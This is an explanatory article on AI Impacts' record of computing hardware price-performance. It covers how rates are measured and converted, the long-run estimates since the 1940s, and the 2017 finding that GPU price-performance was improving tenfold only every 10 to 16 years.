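# AI Impacts' record of computing cost and the evidence that hardware price-performance growth slowed

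## What the record measures and how its rates are expressed

The price-performance of computing hardware is the computing speed a buyer gets for each dollar. It has risen by a factor of more than ten billion since the 1940s. Between 2015 and 2020, AI Impacts, a small research group, compiled public figures to measure how fast it was still rising. The group concluded that a tenfold improvement, which had taken about four years in recent decades, was now taking 10 to 17 years by most of its measures.

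Katja Grace and Paul Christiano founded AI Impacts in 2014. It is based at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, California, and gathers evidence for researchers, philanthropists and policy-makers on the likely effects of human-level AI. It mostly publishes web pages, each on one question or body of evidence, which the staff revise as they learn more.

Interest in hardware prices came from attempts to forecast when a large project could afford as much computing as a human brain performs, on the premise that the brain is something like a very powerful computer. Grace (2015) argued that human-level AI would be disproportionately likely to arrive around that time. To estimate the date, she needed the price of hardware, how fast it was falling, how much computing a brain does, and the most that anyone would pay.

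In one of Grace's examples, the forecast date depends heavily on the rate. An estimate by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom put the computing needed to emulate a brain at 10¹⁸ operations per second, which cost about $100,000 an hour at 2015 prices. That is three factors of ten above the $100 an hour that Grace used for an expensive human worker. If price-performance improves tenfold every four years, the computing will cost the same as the worker in 2027, but if each tenfold improvement takes 16 years, the date is 2063. An error of a factor of ten in the starting price matters less, because it moves the date by only one "tenfold time", the number of years price-performance takes to improve tenfold.

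Grace (2017) argued in *Price performance Moore's Law seems slow* that the usual rate was worth checking because forecasters often took it for granted and anyone could test whether that assumption had already failed.

### The pages that make up the record

In order of the data they hold, the main pages and their headline figures are:

- March 2015, long-run trends: AI Impacts' *Trends in the cost of computing* (2015). Tenfold about every four years over the last quarter of a century.
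- April 2015, price snapshot: AI Impacts' *2015 FLOPS prices* (2018). About $3 for a billion operations per second at the cheapest.
- November 2017, price snapshot: AI Impacts' *Current FLOPS prices* (2015). Between $0.03 and $3 for the same speed.
- November 2017, recent trend: AI Impacts' *2017 trend in the cost of computing* (2017). Tenfold every 10 to 16 years.
- February 2018, price snapshot: AI Impacts' *2018 price of performance by Tensor Processing Units*, on Google's rented machine-learning chips. About a billion operations per second per dollar, over a three-year rental.
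- March 2020, graphics processors: AI Impacts' *2019 recent trends in GPU price per FLOPS* (2020). Tenfold every 17, 10 or 5 years, depending on the kind of operation.

Asya Bergal, the main author of the March 2020 study, also wrote a companion, *2019 recent trends in Geekbench score per CPU price*, on central processing units (CPUs), the general-purpose chips in ordinary computers. Bergal found growth of about 16% a year from 2006 to 2020, or tenfold in about 16 years. AI Impacts' *Index of articles about hardware* lists further pages on supercomputers, memory, storage and the speed of communication inside a machine. Of these, only the supercomputer page deals with the price of calculation.

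AI Impacts edits its pages in place, so the date at the top of a page can easily be two years off for a given figure. The long-run page is dated March 2015 but now also reports the slower rate that the group found in 2017. *Current FLOPS prices* first appeared on 1 April 2015, but most of its prices are from late 2017. In January 2018, AI Impacts moved the prices it had originally collected for that page to a separate page.

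### Units of speed

Most of the record gives speed in FLOPS, or floating-point operations per second. These are operations such as addition and multiplication on numbers with a movable decimal point. One GFLOPS is a billion of these operations per second. Some pages give dollars per GFLOPS and others give the reciprocal, GFLOPS per dollar, so $0.03 per GFLOPS is about 33 GFLOPS per dollar.

The older datasets use MIPS, millions of instructions per second. In *The Progress of Computing* (2001), a history of computing costs, the Yale economist William Nordhaus defines MIPS as the clock rate divided by the number of cycles per instruction, then divided by a million. A machine that executes 10 million instructions in two seconds runs at 5 MIPS. Nordhaus points out that the definition doesn't specify the size of the numbers or the kind of instruction, even though a division takes far more work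 than an addition. Testers later addressed this by running a standard program called Dhrystone and comparing the result with that of a reference computer, the VAX 11-780, whose speed was defined as exactly 1 MIPS.

MIPS cannot be converted exactly to FLOPS. Grace used a relationship that Sandberg and Bostrom had fitted to real machines, in which millions of FLOPS equal 2.3 × MIPS^0.89. Because the exponent is below one, a tenfold rise in MIPS corresponds to only about a 7.8-fold rise in FLOPS. The same hardware should therefore appear to improve somewhat faster when measured in MIPS than in FLOPS.

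FLOPS figures also differ in how people obtain them. Peak performance is calculated from the chip's specifications. The notes to AI Impacts' 2020 study include a worked example for an Nvidia graphics processing unit (GPU), the K40m. The chip has 15 blocks of 64 arithmetic units, and each unit can finish one fused multiply-add (a multiplication and an addition in a single step, counted as two operations) per clock cycle. At 745 million cycles per second, its peak is 15 × 64 × 2 × 745 million, or 1.43 trillion FLOPS. The chip reaches this peak only if every unit performs this operation in every cycle, which seldom happens in real programs.

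Benchmark performance is what a machine achieves on a test program. LINPACK, the usual test for supercomputers, solves a large set of linear equations and gives its result in FLOPS. The commercial benchmarks Passmark and Geekbench use their own scores, which are good for following a trend but hard to compare with other measures and can change between versions. AI Impacts' *Computing hardware performance data collections* (2017), a list of sixteen public datasets, warns that two versions of Geekbench gave results for the same hardware that differed by a factor of about five.

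AI Impacts thought peak figures were anywhere from slightly optimistic to ten times too high. This doesn't affect the measured growth rate if every chip reaches the same fraction of its peak. The group's impression was that this fraction had been roughly constant, but it did not measure it, and its own notes include a reason for doubt. An engineer cited there, Grigory Sapunov, knew of nobody who had come near the advertised 120 trillion FLOPS of Nvidia's Tensor Cores, circuits that only perform fused multiply-adds. If newer chips reach a smaller fraction of their peaks than older ones did, peak figures overstate progress.

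Price-performance also depends on precision, the number of bits a chip uses to store each number. Double precision uses 64 bits, single precision 32 (about seven decimal digits) and half precision 16. Fewer bits mean less work per operation, and half precision is often good enough for machine learning. But space on a chip is limited, and transistors used for one kind of arithmetic are not available for another, so chips can improve quickly at half precision while improving slowly at single precision. A price per GFLOPS is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the precision. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) avoids this problem by charting only 32-bit performance, and it also adjusts prices for inflation.

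Adjusting for inflation matters when prices fall this slowly. If general prices rise 2% a year, a real price fall of 13% a year is a nominal fall of only 11.3%, and the time for a tenfold fall increases from 16.5 years to about 19. The same 2% would make little difference to a trend that halves prices every year or so.

### Straight lines and Moore's law

Charts of computing prices nearly always have a logarithmic vertical axis, on which equal steps up represent multiplication by the same factor. If price-performance starts at P₀ and grows by a fraction g each year, then after t years it is P₀(1 + g)^t, and its base-10 logarithm is log P₀ + t × log(1 + g). A constant rate of improvement therefore appears as a straight line. Its slope, log(1 + g), is the number of orders of magnitude gained per year, and one divided by the slope is the tenfold time in years. If growth slows, the line bends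 towards the horizontal.

Grace remarked that a trend crossing ten or fifteen orders of magnitude on such a chart is still visible even if each point is only accurate to within three orders of magnitude. Over the six years from 2011 to 2017, though, growth at the trend rate of tenfold every four years would produce 1.5 orders of magnitude of progress, and growth three times slower, at tenfold every twelve years, would produce 0.5. The difference is a factor of ten, which is as large as the possible gap between a chip's peak and its real performance. The choice of measure is therefore the main difficulty in the recent data, although it is harmless in the long-run data.

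AI Impacts sometimes calls the trend in computing per dollar "price-performance Moore's law". Moore's law itself is about the number of transistors on a chip. Gordon Moore projected in 1965 that this number would keep doubling about every year, and IEEE's *Moore's Law* records that in 1975 he lengthened the doubling time to about two years. Our World in Data's *Moore's law has accurately predicted the progress in transistor counts* reports that the average processor had 2,308 transistors in 1971 and 58.2 billion in 2021, a doubling every 2.03 years.

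Transistors are an input to computing, so speed and price need not improve at the same rate as transistor counts. For a long time, smaller transistors used proportionately less power, so designers could fit more on a chip without making it run hotter. That relationship, known as Dennard scaling, broke down around 2004, and clock speeds stalled soon afterwards while transistor counts kept rising. *Twenty-first century progress in computing* (Coyle and Hampton, 2023) compared CPU benchmark scores from 1998 to 2023 with Moore's law and found that performance grew more slowly throughout.

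Price-performance has at times grown faster than transistor counts. A doubling of transistor counts every two years is a tenfold gain every 6.6 years, whereas the baseline for price-performance is a tenfold gain every four years, or a doubling every 1.2 years. Growth in computing per dollar could therefore slow considerably without any change in the growth of transistor counts, and a slowdown in one is poor evidence about the other.

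Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang, causes similar confusion. It describes the speed of Nvidia's GPUs, and Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price performance* lists it at a doubling every 1.08 years. That figure doesn't account for price. It also mixes precisions by counting 16-bit operations on older chips and operations of as few as 4 bits on newer ones, an objection raised in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026).

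### Converting between rates

If the price of a given speed falls by a fraction d each year, then after T years it has shrunk to (1 − d)^T of what it was. Setting this equal to one tenth and solving for T gives:

tenfold time = ln 10 / −ln(1 − d)

A price that falls 13% a year takes 16.5 years to fall tenfold (ln 10 / −ln 0.87 = 2.303 / 0.139). AI Impacts gives about 17 years for the same trend because it rounded the yearly rate; a tenfold fall in exactly 17 years corresponds to 12.7% a year.

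If a source instead gives the annual growth rate g of speed per dollar, the tenfold time in years is ln 10 / ln(1 + g). Growth of 80% a year gives 2.303 / 0.588, or 3.9 years. The doubling time is the tenfold time multiplied by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2. Speed per dollar therefore doubles in 5.0 years in the first example and 1.2 years in the second.

| Tenfold time (years) | Doubling time (years) | Yearly growth in speed per dollar | Yearly fall in price of a given speed | Orders of magnitude per year |
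| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.2 | 77.8% | 43.8% | 0.25 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 58.5% | 36.9% | 0.20 |
| 10 | 3.0 | 25.9% | 20.6% | 0.10 |
| 16 | 4.8 | 15.5% | 13.4% | 0.063 |
| 17 | 5.1 | 14.5% | 12.7% | 0.059 |

The two percentage columns describe the same change and are easy to mix up, particularly at high rates. If speed per dollar grows by 80%, the price of the same computing speed falls by 44%, because the buyer now pays 1/1.8 of the old price.

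The formula can also reveal errors. In the 2020 study, one trend for half-precision operations, covering 2015 and 2016, appears as both a fall of 14% a year and a tenfold fall in about 8 years. These figures are inconsistent, because a tenfold fall would take about 15 years at 14% a year, and doing it in 8 years would require a fall of 25% a year.

AI Impacts converts a purchase price into an hourly price by spreading it over an assumed life of three years, or about 26,300 hours. At $3 per GFLOPS, one GFLOPS for one hour comes to $0.00011, which is the figure in the April 2015 snapshot. The November 2017 snapshot also lists $3 per GFLOPS, as the top of its range, but gives the hourly price as $0.000011, which is too low by a factor of ten. The hourly price at the bottom of the range is too low by the same factor.

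Logarithmic rates are a last source of error. Economists often estimate a trend by regressing the logarithm of a price on the year, and readers can mistake the resulting coefficient for a percentage. With natural logarithms, a coefficient of −0.13 means a price fall of 12.2% a year and a tenfold time of 17.7 years, close enough to 13% a year that the difference rarely matters. With base-10 logarithms, the same coefficient means a fall of 26% a year and a tenfold time of 7.7 years. Coyle and Hampton use base 10 and describe sums of their coefficients as average annual rates, so a reader who takes those numbers for percentages will underestimate the speed of progress by more than half.

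A source's totals sometimes show which kind of rate it uses. Nordhaus reports average growth of 55% a year from 1940 to 2001, and a total improvement since 1900 of between 1 and 5 trillion times. Ordinary compounding at 55% for 61 years gives a factor of about 0.4 trillion, which fits his total once the modest gains before 1940 are included. If 55% were a natural-log rate, the factor would be roughly 370 trillion, far more than his total. His figure is therefore an ordinary percentage, and at that rate a tenfold improvement takes 5.3 years.

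## The long-run baseline from the 1940s to 2014

AI Impacts got its baseline of four years by comparing four long-run estimates by other people. In 2001 Nordhaus estimated that computing per dollar had grown 55% a year since 1940, and about 80% a year in the 1980s and 1990s. In 2008 Sandberg and Bostrom, then at the University of Oxford, fitted trends to John McCallum's public table of computer speeds and prices. *Exponential and non-exponential trends in information technology* (2014), by Lila Rieber and Luke Muehlhauser, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, extended a series on MIPS per dollar that Heebyung Koh and Christopher Magee had published in 2006. The fourth estimate came from a short Wikipedia table of the cheapest hardware that could reach one GFLOPS in various years.

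| Estimate | Unit of speed | Period | Tenfold time, whole period (years) | Tenfold time, latest stretch (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nordhaus | Standard operations, close to MIPS | 1940–2001 | 5.3 | 3.9 (from 1980) |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | MIPS | 1944 to early 2000s | 5.6 | 3.5 |
| Sandberg and Bostrom | FLOPS, on LINPACK | Up to early 2000s | 7.7 | No estimate |
| Muehlhauser and Rieber | MIPS | 1940–2014 | 5.2 | 4.0 (from 2000) |
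| Wikipedia table | FLOPS, mixed measures | 1961–2015 | 3.9 | 3.2 (from 1997) |

The Muehlhauser-Rieber and Wikipedia figures come from AI Impacts' readings of the data, which were 14.2 orders of magnitude in 74 years for Muehlhauser-Rieber and 14 in 54 years for Wikipedia. Over the whole period, price-performance grew tenfold every 5 to 5.6 years in the three series measured in MIPS or something close to it. For recent decades, AI Impacts reported tenfold growth every 3.5 to 4 years from all four sources, although its own count for the Wikipedia table since 1997 (5.7 orders of magnitude in 18 years) implies 3.2 years.

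All of these rates depend on starting in the 1940s. A trend line that started in 1900 would average the slow growth before then with the fast growth that followed. In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, the published version of his study, Nordhaus (2007) found that the real price of computing fell by about 0.6% a year before 1945, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. His best estimate for the break in the trend was 1944, though neighbouring years fitted the data almost as well. In the Muehlhauser-Rieber chart, AI Impacts saw price-performance grow by only 2.4 orders of magnitude in the 48 years before the 1940s, or tenfold every 20 years.

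### Rating ENIAC and a personal computer on one scale

Plotting a trend line requires measuring every machine's speed in the same unit. This is awkward when the machines differ as much as ENIAC, a 1946 electronic computer that did arithmetic for scientists and had about 100 bytes of memory, and a personal computer bought in 2001 for word processing and games.

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, devised the method behind much of the record. He cared about the history of computing power because he thought it set the pace for intelligent machines. Moravec (1998), in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, put the human brain at about 100 million MIPS by scaling up from the retina. To compare old machines with new ones, he defined computing power as the information a machine delivers per second:

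computing power = [6 + log₂(memory) + word length / 2] / [(7 × addition time + multiplication time) / 8]

The numerator is roughly the number of bits one operation handles. It rises with memory size and word length, the number of bits the machine treats as a unit. The denominator is the average time per operation, assuming a program does seven additions for every multiplication.

The appendix to Nordhaus's July 2001 draft has enough data to apply the formula to ENIAC. The machine did 5,000 additions or 333 multiplications a second, and its word was ten decimal digits, or about 33 bits. The numerator is therefore 6 + 9.6 + 16.6 = 32.2 bits, and the average operation took 0.00055 seconds, which gives about 58,600 units of power. Nordhaus counted 20 million units as 1 MIPS, so ENIAC's power was 0.0029 MIPS, within about 1% of the figure in his appendix. His representative machine for 2001 ran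 at 3,100 MIPS, about a million times faster.

The formula needs only a few facts, which historians can find for nearly every computer since 1940. But it leaves out everything a machine does besides adding and multiplying, including waiting for input.

Kenneth Knight of the RAND Corporation took a more empirical approach in 1966. According to the 2002 draft by Nordhaus, Knight measured five kinds of operation and counted how often each occurred in 100 scientific problems and nine commercial programs on IBM machines. His index is approximately a million times the square root of

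(word length − 7) × memory / (calculation time + input-output time)

A fast processor with slow input and output therefore scores worse on Knight's index than on Moravec's. Nordhaus could not find Knight's underlying measurements, but the finished ratings survive. The Shape of Code's *Cost/performance analysis of 1944-1967 computers* (2016) describes ratings for 225 computers from 1944 to 1963 and 63 more from 1963 to 1967. Knight expressed each computer's price as the seconds of machine time a dollar would rent, because most users rented computers in those years.

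For machines from the 1980s onwards, Nordhaus switched to benchmark programs. He began with Dhrystone and later used SPEC, a suite that by 2000 included chess, word processing and a particle physics simulation. Each change of test required a conversion rate. In the 2001 draft, Nordhaus treated 1,758 Dhrystones as 1 MIPS, one point on the 1995 SPEC test as 40 MIPS, and one point on the 2000 test as 4 MIPS. Small errors in these rates could accumulate from one test to the next.

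In the 2007 paper, Nordhaus tested whether the links in the chained index had distorted its long-run slope. A colleague timed a 1.7 GHz Dell computer, which took 315 seconds to do a trillion additions and 60 seconds to do 100 billion multiplications. With these times, Moravec's formula gives the Dell a speed 470 billion times that of a person with pencil and paper, while the chained index gives 410 billion times. The 15% gap is negligible over eleven orders of magnitude, so the links probably have not distorted the slope, at least for simple arithmetic.

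The choice of test has a bigger effect over a single decade. Between 1992 and 2002, speed per dollar grew at a log rate of 62% a year in Nordhaus's index and 52% on WorldBench, a test of ordinary office programs. At those rates, tenfold growth takes 3.7 and 4.4 years respectively. In a comparison of the same 30 machines over eleven months, WorldBench showed improvement of 24% a year and SYSmark98, a rival office test, showed 38%. Nordhaus asked the publishers about the difference and got no explanation.

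### Prices and the mislabelled axis

Nordhaus also had to make assumptions about price, because early users rented computers and later ones bought them. He converted each purchase price into an hourly cost by charging 10% a year for interest and 10% for depreciation, and assuming 2,000 hours of use a year. A $1,000 computer therefore costs $200 a year, or 10 cents an hour, plus running costs. AI Impacts assumes a three-year life and gets 3.8 cents an hour for the same computer, mainly because it assumes the machine runs continuously.

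Nordhaus lowered the depreciation rate from 30% in the 2001 draft to 20% in 2002 and 10% in 2007. Going from 30% to 10% halves the capital cost of every machine, which moves all the points on a logarithmic chart by the same distance and does not change the slope. Ten percent is low for equipment whose replacement becomes ten times cheaper every four or five years, but a constant error in the rate would not affect the measured growth either.

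The hourly cost probably also explains why AI Impacts found that the vertical axis of the main chart in a later 2001 version of the paper seemed wrong by about seven orders of magnitude. In the July 2001 draft, Nordhaus labelled the axis as cost per MIPS, a price for speed, but the numbers on it match another column of his data, the cost of carrying out a million calculations. His representative 2001 machine cost $1,730 and ran at 3,100 MIPS, or $0.56 per MIPS, while a million calculations on it cost $0.000000043. The two figures differ by a factor of 13 million, or about seven orders of magnitude. A current price of computing read off that axis would therefore be badly wrong, but the growth rate would be about right.

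A more lasting difficulty is that Nordhaus priced whole computers. In late 2005, an Intel processor sold for $218 and the Dell computer that contained it for $809. The rest paid for disks, software, a case and assembly, which a 1965 buyer mostly did without. Nordhaus calculated that if computation's share of a computer's price fell from 100% in 1965 to 25% in 2005, leaving out the extras would raise the annual price fall from 45% to 48%. In log rates, that shortens the tenfold time from 5.1 to 4.8 years. The correction is small when spread over forty years, but comparing Nordhaus's series with a later one that prices only graphics cards introduces all of it at once, as a fourfold jump.

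### Growth by decade

For the 2007 paper, Nordhaus fitted a line to the real prices of 235 devices, with a slope that could change every ten years. His rates are natural-log rates, so the time for a tenfold change is 2.303 divided by the rate.

| Period | Log rate of price fall, per year | Growth in speed per dollar, per year | Tenfold time (years) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1945–55 | 45.1% | 57% | 5.1 |
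| 1955–65 | 42.5% | 53% | 5.4 |
| 1965–75 | 36.3% | 44% | 6.3 |
| 1975–85 | 21.6% | 24% | 10.7 |
| 1985–95 | 74.3% | 110% | 3.1 |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 84% | 3.8 |

The four-year norm therefore describes the fastest stretch in the history of computing, which began in the mid-1980s. In each of the four preceding decades, a tenfold improvement in price-performance took at least five years. From 1975 to 1985 it took nearly eleven, which is within the range of 10 to 16 years that AI Impacts later estimated for the 2010s. Price-performance then grew faster over the next decade than in any decade before it.

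It is less certain which decade was slowest and how slow it was. In the 2001 draft, which covered only 107 devices, Nordhaus found that growth was slowest in the 1960s, at a rate of about 12 years per tenfold gain, compared with 7.4 years in the 1970s. The published paper also compares the median machines of successive decades. By that method, growth was slowest from the 1970s to the 1980s, at 8.0 years per tenfold gain. The evidence for a slowdown in 1975 falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance, while the evidence for an acceleration in 1985 is overwhelming. Nordhaus wrote that he could not settle the timing or cause of the slowdown.

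Sandberg and Bostrom found a similar pattern in McCallum's data. When they fitted 20-year windows separately, the time MIPS per dollar took to grow tenfold clustered around 4.4, 8.7 and 3.5 years, with the slowest growth in the 1970s and 1980s. They suggested that growth slowed because manufacturers had begun selling cheap home computers with weak processors. The medians in Nordhaus's paper fit this explanation. Between the 1970s and the 1980s, the median machine's speed only doubled and its fast memory halved, which is hard to explain unless smaller machines had entered the sample.

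If so, part of the slowdown came from a change in the kind of computer people were buying, and part of the later acceleration may have been small machines catching up. The slow decade and the fast one after it average out to a tenfold gain every 4.8 years, close to the long-run rate. Extrapolating a ten-year trend in this record can therefore overestimate or underestimate growth over the next ten years.

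### How independent the four estimates are

AI Impacts pointed out that the long-run figures share data sources, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the data were independent. Nordhaus's 2001 data and Koh and Magee's series both came largely from Moravec, and Muehlhauser and Rieber extended Koh and Magee's series. The two estimates of about five years therefore rest partly on the same data. AI Impacts thought the Wikipedia table and McCallum's data were more independent, but suspected that they drew on similar sources.

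Moravec's data had little documentation, and Nordhaus reported in the 2002 draft that some of it was inaccurate. Letters to the people who had published the figures for the 18 earliest machines in the 2001 version got no useful answers. Nordhaus and Eric Weese, who helped him with the research, found at least partial performance data for ten of those machines. Estimates for the same early machine could differ by a factor of three.

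An error of that size has little effect on a long trend. A factor of three is about half an order of magnitude, so an error in the starting point would change 12 orders of magnitude in 60 years to 11.5 or 12.5, and would change the tenfold time from 5.0 years to 5.2 or 4.8. Errors in Moravec's early data could not make a true tenfold time of eight years look like five. They matter more for the rates of individual decades, because fewer machines determine each slope.

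By 2007 Nordhaus had replaced much of the data. He took data on early machines from US Army manuals and from Knight, and on machines up to 2003 from McCallum. His 2007 paper therefore depended less on Moravec, but it shared its later data with Sandberg and Bostrom. The two studies found similar slow and fast periods, which is weaker confirmation than if their data had been independent. Coyle and Hampton, who later extended the series to newer processors, also started from Nordhaus's workbook.

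McCallum also had to combine different measures of performance in *CPU Price Performance 1944-2003*, which has separate columns for MIPS, LINPACK, several generations of SPEC, thousands of operations per second and addition time, as well as a column for normalised performance. Few machines could have results on all of these tests, since some appeared decades after the oldest machines.

The Koh and Magee series also differs in keeping only the machines that beat every earlier one, whereas Sandberg and Bostrom fitted a line through all the machines in their table, good value or not. *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2011) uses the same method as Koh and Magee. Keeping only record-setters tracks the best value available, and it works with less complete data because leaving out a mediocre machine makes no difference. A single mistaken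 record does more harm, because it excludes the real records that come after it. Nagy and colleagues removed one such entry, a 2001 supercomputer, after Magee confirmed that its data were wrong.

Nagy and colleagues also tested whether growth had been exponential. On all six measures of information technology they studied, including calculations per dollar, they rejected a constant growth rate in favour of one that rises over time. Two straight lines with a break between them fitted about as well. The calculation series goes back to mechanical calculators, so the flat period before the 1940s probably accounts for much of this result. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat any single tenfold time as a constant of the technology. Nagy and colleagues doubted that the acceleration could last.

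Muehlhauser and Rieber extended the MIPS series with figures from four websites on processors and computer hardware and concluded that computing per dollar was still growing exponentially. They expected problems from "dark silicon", which occurs when a chip holds more transistors than it can power at once without overheating. Prices for two kinds of computer memory had already begun to fall more slowly.

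AI Impacts was less sure about the end of that series, which seemed to contain only CPUs and to fall sharply in its last few years. The estimate of 4.0 years for this century uses only two readings from the chart, one at each end of the 14 years, so it depends on which late point the reader picks. The data are no longer available at the address AI Impacts gave, so other researchers can't easily check whether the fall was an early sign of a slowdown or a fault in the added points.

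### The Wikipedia table

The Wikipedia table is the weakest of the four sources but the only one that follows FLOPS per dollar beyond the early 2000s. AI Impacts' *Wikipedia history of GFLOPS costs* (2015) reproduces a version from November 2017. Only two of its entries are from before 1990. The 1961 entry is hypothetical. Reaching one GFLOPS would have taken about 2,400 IBM 7030 supercomputers at $7.78 million each, which comes to $145.5 billion in 2013 dollars. The 1984 entry is a Cray supercomputer at $42.8 million per GFLOPS.

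With so few early entries, one edit can change the long-run rate. AI Impacts counted a price drop of 14 orders of magnitude between 1961 and 2015 in the version of the data it saw in March 2015. The 2017 version shows a drop of 12.3 orders over the same years, which lengthens the time for a tenfold drop from 3.9 to 4.4 years. Both versions show the same drop of 5.7 orders since 1997, so the difference must come from the 1961 entry, whose price editors lowered by a factor of roughly 50.

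The later entries are for different kinds of hardware. In August 2007 the cheapest GFLOPS came from a small home-built cluster, at $52. By March 2011 it came from a cluster of gaming hardware, at $1.80. The price fell 29-fold in under four years, and much of that fall probably reflects the discovery that gaming hardware could do general calculations. The table also mixes peak speeds with measured ones. AI Impacts spent half an hour trying and failing to confirm the 2015 figure, which was less than a tenth of any price it had found itself.

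The newest entry in the table looks cheaper because it uses half precision. Its price of $0.03 per billion operations per second, for October 2017, comes from dividing about $2,050 by 75 trillion operations per second. At single precision the same machine reached 38 trillion, which raises the price to $0.054. The January 2015 entry, a machine with a Radeon R9 295X2 card, is $0.078 at single precision. The printed prices for these two entries imply a rate of decline of tenfold in about six and a half years. With single precision for both, a tenfold decline would take about 17 years. Two machines can't establish a trend, but they show that a table with no fixed rule about precision can hide a slowdown.

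### Choosing between 4, 5 and 7.7 years

AI Impacts had three baselines: a tenfold gain about every four years over the last quarter century, every five years for MIPS since the 1940s, and every 7.7 years for FLOPS since the 1940s. For long-run FLOPS, it chose Sandberg and Bostrom's 7.7 years over Wikipedia's four because Sandberg and Bostrom had on the order of hundreds of entries from before 1990, while Wikipedia had two.

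Sandberg and Bostrom also gave 95% confidence intervals of 5.3 to 5.9 years for MIPS and 6.5 to 9.2 years for FLOPS. They used the bootstrap, which draws many random samples from the data, refits the line to each, and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results. The interval for FLOPS is wider because the data are noisier. Neither interval accounts for systematic errors, such as a poor choice of machines, because every sample would contain the same error.

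Converting between MIPS and FLOPS doesn't fully explain the gap between 5.6 and 7.7 years. With Sandberg and Bostrom's exponent of 0.89, a tenfold time of 5.6 years in MIPS becomes at most 6.3 years in FLOPS, which is still below their interval. The remaining difference probably comes from the selection of machines, since fewer computers had LINPACK results than MIPS ratings. The figure of 7.7 years is the best available average for FLOPS, but it may reflect that sample as much as floating-point hardware in general.

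How large a later slowdown looks depends on the baseline. A tenfold time of 10 to 16 years is 2.5 to 4 times as long as the four-year norm, 2 to 3.2 times as long as the five-year average, and 1.3 to 2.1 times as long as 7.7 years. The four-year norm is the natural comparison for a claim about recent change, because the long-run averages include the slow years before 1985. But three of the four estimates behind it measure MIPS or something similar, whereas AI Impacts' later studies mostly measure peak FLOPS. Sandberg and Bostrom did not separately estimate recent growth in FLOPS per dollar, and AI Impacts could not easily do so from their data. The only baseline in FLOPS per dollar for the decades just before the reported slowdown is therefore the Wikipedia table, which AI Impacts distrusted.

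## The 2017 estimate of a tenfold gain every 10 to 16 years

In November 2017, AI Impacts estimated that the price of the cheapest single-precision computing was falling tenfold every 10 to 16 years. The long-run series mostly ended too early to test whether prices were still falling tenfold every four years, so the group collected new data on graphics processors, mainly for 2011 to 2017.

Errors that barely affect the long-run series are serious over so short a period. Hardware that improves tenfold every 12 years gains only half an order of magnitude in six years. A threefold error at one end of the period could erase that gain or double it to a full order of magnitude, which would imply a tenfold improvement every six years.

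It is much easier to tell that growth was slower than the norm than to tell how slow it was. If the data for those six years were off by a factor of two, a true gain of 0.5 orders of magnitude would appear as 0.2 to 0.8, which implies a tenfold gain every 7.5 to 30 years. Even 7.5 years is well above the norm of four. But over six years, tenfold times of 10 and 16 years lead to prices that differ by a factor of only 1.7, so data with a twofold error could not distinguish between them.

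AI Impacts looked for machines with a known release date, launch price and speed on LINPACK or a similar test, and found few. Some sources gave a speed in "FLOPS" without explaining where the figure came from. The group settled on two datasets, both consisting mainly of GPUs, which were much cheaper per unit of speed than CPUs, supercomputers or rented machines.

### Peak performance at launch prices

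AI Impacts compiled the first dataset from Wikipedia's lists of Nvidia GPUs, AMD GPUs and Xeon Phi chips, which are Intel processors with many cores for parallel calculation. For each processor, the group divided peak single-precision performance by what it believed was the maker's recommended price at launch. It checked only a few of the prices and did not thoroughly check the performance figures.

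AI Impacts excluded the many processors that had no listed price. Public lists still have no launch price for nine of the 17 desktop cards in AMD's Radeon HD 4000 series, which began in 2008. One of the nine, the HD 4730, would have been the best value in the series if it had launched below about $102. Gaps like this distort the trend only if the missing cards were better value than the priced ones, and by more in some years than in others.

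AI Impacts read the rate off the chart by eye. It judged that the best value had improved by between half an order of magnitude in the past eight years (a tenfold gain every 16 years) and a full order of magnitude in the past ten (a tenfold gain every 10 years). The range therefore comes from two periods with different starting dates, not from a margin of error around one rate. If both readings are right, the best value improved by half an order of magnitude in the first two years of the decade, a pace of tenfold every four years, and by the same factor over the next eight years.

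The company's cards fit this pattern. The table below lists some of AMD's best-value cards, plus the R9 280X, which was unusually good at double precision. Prices are not adjusted for inflation.

| AMD card | Launch | Launch price | Peak single-precision GFLOPS | Single-precision GFLOPS per dollar | Double-precision GFLOPS per dollar |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HD 3850 | November 2007 | $179 | 428 | 2.4 | 0.5 |
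| HD 4850 | June 2008 | $199 | 1,000 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| HD 4770 | April 2009 | $109 | 960 | 8.8 | 1.8 |
| R7 260X | Autumn 2013 | $139 | 1,971 | 14.2 | 0.9 |
| R9 280X | Autumn 2013 | $299 | 3,482 | 11.6 | 2.9 |
| RX 480 (4 GB) | June 2016 | $199 | 5,161 | 25.9 | 1.6 |
| RX 580 (4 GB) | April 2017 | $199 | 5,792 | 29.1 | 1.8 |

Between April 2009 and April 2017, the best value rose by a factor of 3.3, a rate that gives a tenfold gain in about 15 years. Measuring from November 2007, 17 months earlier, gives a twelvefold rise and nearly halves the time for a tenfold gain, to under nine years.

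Much of the fast early growth came from a change in design. AMD made the HD 3850 and the HD 4850 on the same manufacturing process, seven months apart. The newer chip had 44% more transistors but two and a half times as many arithmetic units. Such a gain is hard to repeat every year, so the years from 2009 are probably a better guide to the 2010s. A commenter on Epoch AI's later study of GPU prices also thought the years before 2008 looked different and suggested fitting the later years separately. Judging by eye, the commenter put the doubling time after 2008 at more than four years, which means a tenfold gain would take more than 13 years.

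Even the peak speed of a single card is uncertain, because recent GPUs have both a base clock rate and a higher "boost" rate. *Summarizing CPU and GPU Design Trends with Product Data* (Sun, Bohm Agostini and colleagues, 2019), a survey of 4,031 processors, uses only base rates because chips cannot run at the boost rate continuously. For AMD's RX 470, the peak is 3,793 GFLOPS at the base rate and 4,940 at the boost rate. If hardware improves tenfold every 12 years, that 30% gap equals about 16 months of progress. Older cards had no boost rate, so a chart that uses boost rates for newer ones slightly overstates growth.

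### The archived PassMark lists

The second dataset uses measured performance and prices at the time. PassMark, a company that sells benchmarking software, publishes a list of the 50 graphics cards with the best performance per dollar. AI Impacts collected old copies from the Internet Archive to see how the best value had changed over time.

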